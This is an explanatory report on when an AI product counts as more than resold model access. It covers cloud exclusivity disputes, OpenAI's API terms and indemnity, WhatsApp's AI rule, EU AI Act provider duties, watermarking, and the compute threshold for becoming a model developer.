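The *Financial Times* reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said of the contract, "We will sue them if they breach it" (quoted in The Star, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, 2026). Microsoft said publicly that it was confident OpenAI understood its legal obligations. The companies were still in talks, and BTW Media found no public court filing or ruling.

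On 24 April, Stratechery interviewed Altman and Garman about the runtime, now called Bedrock Managed Agents. Altman agreed that Azure gave customers direct access to the API and that the Amazon product was a distinct managed service. He said he felt "very good" about starting that way.

Three days later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, so the distinction stopped mattering. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

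The day after the amendment, OpenAI (2026) launched its models on Bedrock, along with Codex and Managed Agents, in a limited preview. Customers could now call the models directly on AWS, which Amazon's staff had been told not to promise. Amazon (2026) dates the wider rollout of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex to June. In October, OpenAI also brought its models to Google's cloud (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Managed Agents was still in public preview on 1 December, when OpenAI (2026) described its work with AWS.

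Stratechery offers a commercial explanation for the settlement. Many large companies wanted to use AI models on the cloud they already had, which helped Anthropic because its models were available there. Exclusivity gave Azure an advantage over other clouds but reduced the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI (about 27% in October 2025). Microsoft also had less to lose from sales on other clouds than the dispute suggested, because its revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with them, according to the February statement.

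So no court decided whether a stateful runtime is API access. Another developer and cloud provider could sign a contract with the same exclusivity clause and have the same dispute. They could avoid much of it by defining the product by what customers can send to the model and stating whether internal calls count.

### What an ordinary API customer may sell

A small application company usually accepts its supplier's standard terms. OpenAI's services agreement gives customers the right to integrate its services into "Customer Applications" through the API and offer those applications to end users. The clause appears in both the standard agreement published in May 2025 and a version for US federal customers approved on 30 April 2026.

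The agreement prohibits customers from selling access on its own. A customer may not resell or lease access to its account, share login details among several users, or buy, sell or transfer API keys, the codes that identify a customer to the API. It also may not set up the service to get around usage limits. But the agreement refers to authorised resellers, so a company can sell access if OpenAI agrees.

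These clauses do not require a minimum amount of added work. The document assistant and the agent are clearly applications. The thin chat window probably is too, even though the company has added almost nothing to the answers, because its users type into the company's own page and never receive an OpenAI account or key. A relay is less clearly an application. It issues its own keys instead of transferring OpenAI's, but its customers get much the same access as they would from an OpenAI account. A cautious relay operator would ask for a reseller agreement.

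Other suppliers describe the permitted product differently. In terms from April 2025, xAI allowed customers to integrate its services with their own products and offer the resulting "Bundled Services" to end users. This wording implies that the customer already has a product of its own. A thin chat window fits that description less well than it fits OpenAI's, because little of the product would remain without the model.

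OpenAI's main restriction on competition is that customers may not use its outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with some exceptions. This does not stop a company from selling a contract assistant that competes with OpenAI's own legal product, but it could stop the company from using the assistant's best answers to train version 5, the lightly fine-tuned open-weight model. The company might argue that a model specialised in contracts does not compete with OpenAI, but that has been harder to argue since OpenAI started selling a configuration for lawyers.

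The customer is also responsible to OpenAI for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its application. If a user of the contract assistant tries to extract data from OpenAI's systems, OpenAI can hold the application company responsible. In a security emergency, OpenAI can ask the company to suspend a user's account, and if the company is too slow, OpenAI can suspend it directly.

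According to the contract tracker ConductAtlas, a version of OpenAI's agreement dated January 2026 also makes the customer solely responsible for complying with sanctions and export controls when using the service. An application company that sells abroad therefore has to check where its users are, even though OpenAI runs the model.

### Using a customer's own ChatGPT account

An application company can sometimes let users connect their own account with the model supplier. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, allow developers to offer "Sign in with ChatGPT", which connects a user's ChatGPT account, including some of its features, to another company's tool, app or website. Separate terms apply to the developer.

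A company that bought a single ChatGPT subscription and passed all its customers' questions through it would be sharing an account meant for one person. With the sign-in service, each user has their own OpenAI account, and the company supplies software that connects to it. This makes it easier to argue that the company sells only the software and does not resell access to the model, although OpenAI decides which account features are available and can change the terms.

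A company can also build its product inside ChatGPT. OpenAI lets users make customised versions called GPTs, which may consist of little more than a name, instructions and a few uploaded documents. Between OpenAI and the builder, the builder is solely responsible for this material and any output based on it. A lawyer who writes a page of instructions for reviewing contracts and shares the GPT is therefore responsible for its answers, even though OpenAI supplies the model, the chat page and the hosting.

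### Why added work can weaken an indemnity

OpenAI promises to indemnify API customers, which means covering their legal costs and losses, if a third party claims that their use or distribution of the model's output infringes that party's intellectual property. The liability cap in the services agreement does not apply to this promise. For most other claims, the agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a company that spent $40,000 on the API in that period could usually recover no more than $40,000.

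Suppose the contract assistant suggests a clause that closely matches one in a publisher's copyrighted collection, and the publisher sues the application company. The indemnity covers this kind of claim, but it has six exclusions. OpenAI will not pay if:

- the company or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe
- they disabled or ignored OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features
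- someone modified or transformed the output, or used it in combination with products or services from outside OpenAI
- they had no right to use the input or fine-tuning files that produced the output
- the claim concerns trademarks and the use of the output in trade
- the output came from a third party's offering

The third exclusion matters most to application companies. Version 3 of the assistant combines the model's output with the company's document store, and its harness may turn a suggestion into an edit. Version 4 passes the output to email and contract software. Read literally, the exclusion could remove the indemnity from nearly every product built on the API, because companies usually use an API to combine its output with other software.

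A company could argue that the output indemnity's exclusion applies only if the change or combination caused the infringement. OpenAI's other indemnity, which covers claims that the service itself infringes someone's rights, makes this argument harder because its exclusions are explicitly causal. It excludes claims only "to the extent arising from" a combination with other products, and it excludes customer applications only if the claim would not have arisen without them. The output indemnity has no such wording, so a company that depends on it should ask OpenAI to add some.

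A company offering a thin chat window has a stronger claim to the supplier's protection than one offering an agent, because the chat window shows users the model's output unchanged. More work on a product therefore weakens that claim, though it also helps the company argue that it is not reselling access.

In OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025, customers also promised to cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications. A company with a contract assistant could therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal costs as well as its own if a supplier sued them both over a clause the assistant had changed. The version for US federal customers leaves this promise out.

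### WhatsApp's rule on general-purpose assistants

Contracts for other services can also restrict AI products. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of the WhatsApp business platform, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. From 15 January 2026, AI companies could no longer use the platform to offer services whose main function was a general-purpose assistant or similar technology. Businesses could still use AI as an incidental part of another service. For example, an airline could answer booking questions with a chatbot, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact. Meta kept the right to decide whether AI was a service's main function or incidental to it.

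WhatsApp's rule depends on what the customer comes for, not on how much work the company has done. A law firm that uses AI to answer clients' questions on WhatsApp is selling legal services, so its AI is probably incidental. A software company that sells an AI contract assistant through WhatsApp is in a weaker position because the AI is most of what it sells, even though the product is narrow and may have taken years of work. That narrowness would help the company under the Kimi K3 licence.

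Meta said that chatbots had strained a system designed for businesses to talk to their customers. Competition authorities were more concerned that Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, could stay on WhatsApp while its rivals had to leave. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms pending an investigation into possible abuse of a dominant position, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures because, in its preliminary view, the exclusion broke EU competition rules.

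These cases are about the rule's effect on competitors, so a clearer definition of "incidental" would not have solved Meta's problem. A supplier with a small market share could probably apply the same rule without facing a competition case.

### Three tests for the same product

The contracts distinguish a product from API access by retained state, added value or main function, and these tests give different results for the contract assistant. The table covers the case where the assistant runs on an OpenAI model and a software company sells it as a standalone product.

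| Version | Does it retain state? | Is it more than resold access under OpenAI's terms? | Is AI its main function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relay | Usually not | Doubtful without a reseller agreement | Yes |
| 2. Thin chat window | Yes, if it saves past chats | Probably | Yes |
| 3. Document assistant | Only if it remembers earlier reviews | Yes | Probably |
| 4. Agent | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Whether a product retains state between requests is the easiest of these tests to check, but it is a poor measure of how much a company has added. A programmer can give the thin chat window a memory in an afternoon, while a document assistant that took two years to build may keep nothing after reviewing each contract. The test made more sense for Microsoft and OpenAI, who were dividing up cloud business and had reason to care which company ran the software between requests.

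A test based on added value comes closer to what people usually mean by a product of one's own, but it doesn't define how much value is enough. OpenAI's terms avoid this problem by prohibiting particular acts, such as selling keys or leasing an account, and setting no standard for the quality of the application. This gives companies a fairly clear list of what to avoid, but it also allows products that add very little to the model.

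A product's main function can change with the seller even if the software stays the same. If a law firm bought version 3 and offered it to clients as part of its legal advice, the AI would probably become incidental. The result also depends heavily on who applies the test. OpenAI and Microsoft could negotiate over what was "primarily" an API, while a small company on WhatsApp had to accept Meta's decision or persuade a regulator to intervene.

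## When the EU AI Act treats a product as an AI system of its own

The parties to a contract can separate a product from API access however they agree to, but the EU AI Act relies on fixed definitions. Under the Act, much depends on whether a product is an AI system in its own right or only a way to access someone else's. If it is its own system, the company behind it is usually its "provider" and has duties to the people who use the product or read its output.

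### Three questions that identify the provider

The Act's definitions, in *Article 3* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, raise three questions: whether there is an AI system, who developed it or had it developed, and under whose name it reaches the market or goes into use.

An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The contract assistant easily qualifies, because it infers a list of risky clauses from a draft. A web page that only passes text between the user and the model does not qualify by itself, because it does no inference.

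Under the Act, general-purpose AI models are a separate category from AI systems. Such a model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems, but under recital 97 it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Under Article 3, a company that builds a model into an AI system is a "downstream provider", whether or not it supplied the model itself. An application company can therefore be the provider of a system while the model developer remains the provider of the model.

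Development includes having someone else do the work. If a law firm hires programmers to build a contract assistant and gives it to its own lawyers under the firm's name, the firm is the provider. This is true even though the firm doesn't sell the assistant, because the Act counts a company's first use of its own system as "putting into service". The definition also doesn't set a minimum amount of work.

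The same firm is also a deployer, because it uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer takes responsibility for whether and how it uses a system, but need not control the technology. Employees who follow the firm's instructions are not separate deployers. A company that hires an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer either. By the same reasoning, a client does not become a deployer because its law firm used a contract assistant.

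The Commission approved the content of these guidelines as a draft communication on 20 July 2026. Its web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and offers 22 translations as of its last update on 5 November. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

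### A chatbot with a new name

Suppose a company licenses a finished chatbot, replaces the logo and sells subscriptions. Its name is on the product, but it has developed nothing.

Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, gives more weight to development in Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*. He treats a company that connects a thin interface to a finished system, and passes prompts and answers through it, as a deployer. Another company might build an agentic workflow with its own purpose, which acts across the company's systems, retrieves internal documents, follows guardrails and calls a language model as one step among several. Belitz thinks this company will usually have developed a new system and become its provider. Both companies may call the same model through the same API, so the API call doesn't determine their classification. He expects most products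 to fall between these extremes, where classification depends on the details.

The Commission's first example of a provider seems to support the opposite reading. The example is a company that offers a chatbot, image generator or agent in the EU under its own name, with no mention of who built the product. Read alone, it would cover a company that only changed the logo.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission repeats the statutory definition, which requires development, just before the example. It then describes a company that becomes the provider of a new system by modifying another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and putting it into service under its own name. If a new name were enough to make the company the provider of a new system, the modification would be irrelevant.

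Article 25 of the EU AI Act supports the same reading. It expressly makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if the company puts its name on one already on the market. Legislators would have had little reason to write this rule if the general definition already covered every rebranded system. But the argument is not conclusive, because Article 25 would have some purpose even if adding a name were enough to make a company the provider under Article 3. It also ends the original provider's status and mentions contracts that allocate the duties differently.

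On the narrower reading, the company that only changed the logo on an ordinary chatbot is not its provider. If it uses the chatbot to answer its own customers, it is a deployer. If it only sells subscriptions, it looks more like a distributor, the Act's term for a company in the supply chain that makes a system available without being its provider or importer. The original provider keeps its duties in both cases.

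A regulator might still prefer the wider reading because a company that rebrands a system could also remove the notice telling users they are dealing with AI. The original provider must ensure that users know this, but the Commission limits that duty to the system as the provider placed it on the market. If the rebranding company removed the notice, it could be unclear whether either company was responsible for informing users. The regulator could argue that removing the notice modified the system and made the rebranding company a provider.

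The result also depends on whether the supplier sold a system or only a model. Belitz counts an API that returns finished output as a system, so a company that adds a thin interface is only using that system. But the Commission confirms that Article 50, which contains the transparency duties, does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. If a host sells only access to a model, nobody has supplied a system yet. The application company creates the system when it joins the model to a chat window, so it is the system's developer, however little work it did.

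This is probably the better reading for a thin chat window built on a model API. It also places the duty on a company that can perform it, since a host cannot add a notice to a page that someone else designed. But it makes the supplier the provider of a rebranded chatbot and the seller the provider of one assembled from a model, even if the two chatbots have identical screens.

### The contract assistant, versions 1 to 4

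The table assumes that the seller offers each version in the EU under its own name, and that an outside host supplies access to a model.

| Version | Is the seller the provider of an AI system? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relay | Probably not | Customers get access to a model and build their own systems |
| 2. Thin chat window | Probably, but disputed | The seller turns a model into something people can use |
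| 3. Document assistant | Very likely | Instructions and retrieval give the product its own purpose |
| 4. Agent | Yes | The seller has built software that plans and acts around the model |

The relay is not a deployer either, because its customers decide what to use the model for. If a court agreed with Belitz that an API can be a finished system, the relay would probably be a distributor of that system. It would still have no duties under Article 50, which covers only providers and deployers.

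If the host supplied a finished chatbot and the seller of the thin chat window only embedded it in its own page, the seller would have a good argument that the host, rather than the seller, was the provider.

The document assistant only adds text to a prompt, but the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. The seller's documents describe a product for contract review, while the host's describe a model for almost any task. It would be odd to treat the host as the provider of a contract-review product it has never described or tested.

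A law firm that buys the assistant is normally just a deployer. The European Commission says deployers include customers that integrate a product into their existing processes without needing to modify it or add components. If the firm builds its own agent around the assistant, it may become the provider of a second system, while the seller remains responsible for the first.

### High-risk uses and Article 25

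Most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is systems intended for purposes listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A high-risk system needs risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, and its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements.

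Under Article 25, a company that did not create a high-risk system becomes its provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

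Reviewing supply contracts is not normally high-risk, so the contract assistant falls outside these rules. If a customer adapted it to judge freelancers' performance and choose whose contracts to renew, the rules could apply because it could fall under the employment category in Annex III. Annex III also covers the administration of justice, so a version for judges would need a separate assessment.

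#### Substantial modification

A change counts as a substantial modification if the original provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the system was assessed for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a research centre on European regulation, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance records, and builds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE thinks these changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

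Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the same system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest 12 months of applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. None of these adds a new function, but each could change who gets an interview. The vendor might also replace the underlying language model with a newer one, which could significantly alter the system's accuracy. How a change is classified depends heavily on the first assessment, so a vendor that plans for such changes gives itself and its customers more freedom to make them.

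A change to one system can also affect other, unmodified systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risks before surgery, a second to suggest anaesthetic doses based on that score, and a third to set alarm thresholds on the ward, also based on the score. The vendor of the scoring system updates it within its planned limits, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the distribution of scores changes, and the other two systems may not have been tested on the new one. Article 25 covers modifications to a particular system and does not clearly identify who is responsible for risks that arise from the combination.

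#### A change of purpose

CERRE's clearest example of a change of purpose is a recruiting tool. A company licenses a general-purpose assistant and connects to it through an API. Its software inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt, and the assistant returns a ranked shortlist with a reason for each candidate. This change of purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has made no technical changes to the assistant and may have written little more than a template.

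The case is less clear if the company gives the general assistant to all its employees, including personnel staff. The personnel staff rank the candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE finds a similar problem at a university where lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work by hand.

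The Act ties a product's intended purpose to the provider's own description of it, so a single employee's prompt is a weak basis for saying that the company has changed that purpose. The company has a weaker defence if it tells the whole department to use the assistant to compare every candidate and distributes a standard prompt, because it then has something close to the recruiting tool without the software around it.

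The Act also lets providers classify some Annex III systems as not high-risk, including systems that only perform a preparatory task. A system that summarises CVs before a person reads them might qualify, unless it profiles people. A CERRE paper warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers of high-risk systems. CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a higher threshold, supported or contributed to the paper. The concern is still reasonable, since a small employer could hardly carry out a conformity assessment because one manager had summarised some CVs.

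An agent can start a high-risk task without anyone choosing it. Suppose a company tells a general agent to reduce delays in its customer service department. The agent reads staff records, identifies the slowest employees and recommends moving them to other work. Nobody has adapted or advertised the agent for evaluating workers, so it is unclear who changed its purpose. CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases.

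The Commission has begun to address agents in its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which it opened for consultation on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends its approach to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This would make it harder to escape the rules by splitting a recruiting task among several agents. The draft would not by itself determine whether the agent's supplier or the customer should have prevented an action that neither intended.

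#### What the original provider still owes

When Article 25 makes another company the provider, the original provider loses that status for that system but must still help the new provider comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

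The seller of the contract assistant can avoid these duties by clearly specifying, for example in its terms and instructions, that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the Act does not settle what form this restriction must take, or whether the seller must also block high-risk uses technically.

Prohibiting high-risk changes may not release a supplier completely, because a company that has built its product into a high-risk system could still ask it for help. A separate part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with suppliers of the systems, models and other components inside it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This rule has no opt-out for suppliers that prohibit high-risk changes, and its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

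Suppliers may not learn that a company has modified their system. CERRE finds no direct duty on the company to tell the original provider, and a supplier with thousands of API customers may have no practical way to monitor what they build.

### Notices and watermarks

For ordinary products, the more immediate consequence of being a provider is that Article 50 applies. Under it, providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must make generated text, images, audio and video identifiable as artificial.

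The notice can often be a label near the text box or a sentence at the start of a chat, but a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. No notice is needed if the use of AI is obvious, as in the Commission's example of an internal legal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. A contract assistant for an in-house legal team could therefore omit the notice. It would not be safe to omit it from a version for the general public, which might also need periodic reminders because the Commission names legal assistance as an area where users are more likely to be misled.

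If version 4 negotiates directly with suppliers by email, the European Commission expects it to disclose that it is an AI agent and on whose behalf it is acting. The provider may not know in advance whom the agent will contact, so it should design the agent to identify itself whenever the agent is reasonably likely to reach a person. If a lawyer properly reviews each message and sends it personally, the supplier is dealing with the lawyer, but merely having the option to review messages is not enough.

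#### Which outputs need a mark

The marking duty requires a signal that software can read, together with a way for people to check for it. The result depends on what the contract assistant does with the text:

| Output | Does it need a mark? |
|---|---|
| Corrected grammar or a translation of the draft | No |
| Existing clauses, extracted and sorted without a summary | Probably not |
| A summary of the draft | Yes, unless another exception applies |
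| A clause rewritten to change its meaning | Yes, unless another exception applies |
| An agent's internal reasoning or a web request | No |

The Commission also allows a narrow exception for some business applications. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited and predetermined group of professionals at the provider and the deployer may use it, and the provider must have safeguards to keep it from leaving the company. A redrafted clause does not qualify because the customer intends to send it to the other side. An internal list of risks might meet the last two conditions, but legal advice is probably not "strictly technical", even though the Commission includes internal documentation among its examples.

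#### Relying on the model developer's mark

The application company can rely on a mark from the model developer or another supplier, but only if it can demonstrate that the mark meets the Act's requirements. The supplier may have no duty to provide a suitable mark, because the Commission only encourages developers of general-purpose models to add one at the model level.

This is a particular problem for text. An image file can carry signed information about its origin and a hidden pattern in its pixels, but plain text has nowhere to store such information, so a watermark usually has to be a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. An application company that receives finished text through an API cannot control those choices. Even if the model's developer adds a watermark, the contract assistant's harness might weaken it by rewriting the answer.

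Belitz, in the Conventus Law article, found that one major developer was watermarking text in its consumer products, but that nobody had confirmed by late July 2026 whether it did the same for API customers. Comparable marks from other developers were rare. He also concluded that watermarking text after it is generated was not yet an established technique.

The Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible. This test is objective, so having few engineers is no excuse, although the cost of a technique can be relevant. Belitz recommends that a company without a reliable text watermark do as much as it can and document why it stopped there. The seller of the contract assistant could sign the information in any Word file it exports, keep a searchable record of generated text and provide a tool for checking documents against that record. A clause copied from the file into an email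 would lose the signature, but the tool might still find it in the record.

A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content provides a more detailed benchmark. Under the code, free-form text outputs of at least 200 tokens should carry a watermark, which would cover most of the assistant's summaries but few of its short comments. The Commission describes the code as the only framework recognised across the EU for showing compliance. However, signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and a company can use other methods if it can justify them.

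An application company should therefore ask its host whether the API output carries a mark, how well the mark survives editing and who can check it. The company can put the answers in the contract and claim damages if those answers are wrong, but a regulator can still hold the company responsible as the provider.

### Dates, fines and supervisors

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed some duties and left others on their original schedule.

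| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Notices for interactive systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking by generative systems first marketed from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III purposes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A contract assistant launched in May 2026 had until 2 December to add its marks, while one launched in September needed them at launch. Both had to give any required notices from their first day under the new rules. The transition period has now ended.

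The legislators delayed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the article's rebranding rule will not apply to recruiting tools and other Annex III systems until December 2027. The European Parliament and Council explain that if a type and model of high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes its design.

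Breaking the transparency rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with €2 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €60,000, and a large company with €1 billion up to €30 million.

Which authority supervises an AI system depends partly on who developed its underlying model. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has exclusive authority over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. The Omnibus extended this authority to cases where the model's provider and the system's provider belong to the same undertaking, broadly a single corporate group. If the model comes from an unrelated company, a national market surveillance authority normally supervises the system.

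The AI Office would thus normally supervise OpenAI's own model configured for legal work, while a national authority would supervise Harvey's product built on the same model. A law firm that uses OpenAI's product would also remain under national supervision as a deployer, because it is not part of OpenAI's group. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act. Within four months, the office must either say that it will investigate or explain why it won't.

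The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that national authorities keep control of AI systems in several sensitive areas, even when the model and system come from the same company. These include critical infrastructure, products covered by EU safety law, the administration of justice, and certain systems from law enforcement bodies and financial institutions. The AI Office, however, supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, even if the model comes from another company.

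A company that buys access to a model can therefore come under a different supervisor without changing what its customers see. If it replaces the outside model with one from its own corporate group, supervision of the contract assistant would normally move from a national authority to the AI Office. The same could happen if the company retrains an open-weight model so extensively that the Act treats the company as the provider of the resulting model.

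## How much retraining makes a company a model developer

Under the EU AI Act, a company can create a new model by fine-tuning someone else's, but the Act doesn't specify how much training that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

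The Commission approved the draft text on 18 July 2025 and formally enacted it in November, according to BioDiritto's *EU* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### How the Commission counts training

Engineers measure training effort, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. For a typical large language model, the total is roughly:

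C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

A company can also work from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

A company can estimate the amount of computation used in retraining by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method if the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

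The Commission normally considers a model to be a general-purpose AI model if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", such as serious harm to public health or security across the EU.

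The lower threshold is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A company that built its contract model from a general language model would have trouble using this exception, because the model could probably still translate, write emails and answer questions about history.

### The one-third rule

If the original model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, another company that modifies it becomes the provider of the modified version when it adds more than about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training. At that point, the company has contributed a quarter of the modified model's total training compute.

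When a company retrains all the weights on new text, the number of parameters is the same as in the original training, so it can just compare token counts. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to count as a model developer. A law firm with a million contracts of 10,000 tokens each has 10 billion tokens, so it would have to run through its whole archive more than 500 times.

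A company is more likely to cross the threshold through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. LoRA, the method Harvey used for Tenet, trains only small tables of numbers, but it doesn't reduce compute in proportion because each training step still runs the whole model.

The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. If Moonshot tripled the training compute of one of its own models, the Commission would still regard it as the same model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, later training by the original provider or on its behalf never creates a new model.

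It can be unclear who modified the model. Suppose the seller of the contract assistant uploads examples to a developer's fine-tuning service and then uses the customised model through an API. The seller chose the examples, but the developer ran the training and kept the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor, which suggests the developer would often remain the model's only provider.

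Several companies can also modify a model in turn. If one adds 30% of the original compute and a second then adds the same amount, the final model has had 60% more training, but neither company has crossed the threshold. The guidelines don't explain whether a single company must add up its own successive rounds of training. Adding them up would be prudent, since a company could otherwise avoid the rule by releasing a new version every few months.

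### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not publish how much compute they used. A company can count an open-weight model's parameters and may be able to find the number of training tokens, and these two numbers are enough to estimate the compute. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant general threshold instead.

| Original model | Added compute that makes the modifier a provider |
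|---|---|
| Known to have taken 10²⁴ FLOP | More than 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | More than 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | More than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

These fallbacks are usually stricter than the ordinary rule. Training a general-purpose model normally takes more than 10²³ FLOP, so a third of the actual amount would be more than 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. If a developer keeps its compute secret, its customers can therefore more easily become providers by accident.

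### Versions 5 and 6 of the contract assistant

Suppose the seller of version 5, the lightly fine-tuned model, rents 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. In one of its examples, the Commission gives this chip a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training reaches half of it. The calculation is:

64 chips × 604,800 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

The table compares this with a longer run on the same chips and with a version 6 in which the company contributes 60% of the finished model's compute. In each case the original model has no systemic risk and actually took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

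| Version | Added compute | Share of the original | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, trained for one week | 1.9 × 10²² | 1.9% | No | No |
| 5, trained for four weeks | 7.7 × 10²² | 7.7% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 150% | Yes | Yes |

Version 6 always crosses the ordinary threshold, because a company that contributed most of the total compute must have used more than the original developer. Version 5 normally stays far below that threshold. The training and the resulting model are the same in both columns, so the four-week run is an exception only because of the developer's secrecy.

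Whether Tenet makes Harvey a model developer could depend on which fallback threshold applies. If Harvey's roughly 150 B300 chips ran continuously for the two months of training, at the speed in the Commission's H100 example, they performed about 3.8 × 10²³ operations. The true figure could be higher because the B300 is faster, or lower because Harvey probably didn't keep every chip busy the whole time. If Harvey could not estimate the compute used to train Kimi K3, this estimate would be about a ninth of the fallback threshold for a systemic-risk model, but more than 11 times the threshold for an ordinary one. As a research preview, Tenet may have been outside these rules anyway, because the Act excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are put on the market.

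The seller of version 6 cannot avoid the rules by keeping its weights private. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when a company builds it into a chatbot or mobile app and offers the product in the EU. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for other people. A law firm that heavily retrained a model and used it only to review clients' contracts could therefore be the provider of a general-purpose model, even if its clients never used the model themselves.

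### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of Composer 2's compute went into the base model, eWeek reported. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

*A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) says that Cursor first gave the base model more of its original kind of training, on data that emphasised code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The newsletter article *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85% for Composer 2.5, which has the same base. At that share, Cursor would have used about 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base model, or 17 times the threshold.

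Robinson may not have counted compute the way the Commission does. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to generating attempts, and it isn't clear how much of this qualifies. The uncertainty probably doesn't matter for Composer 2, because Cursor would fall below the threshold only if about 89% of its added compute did not count.

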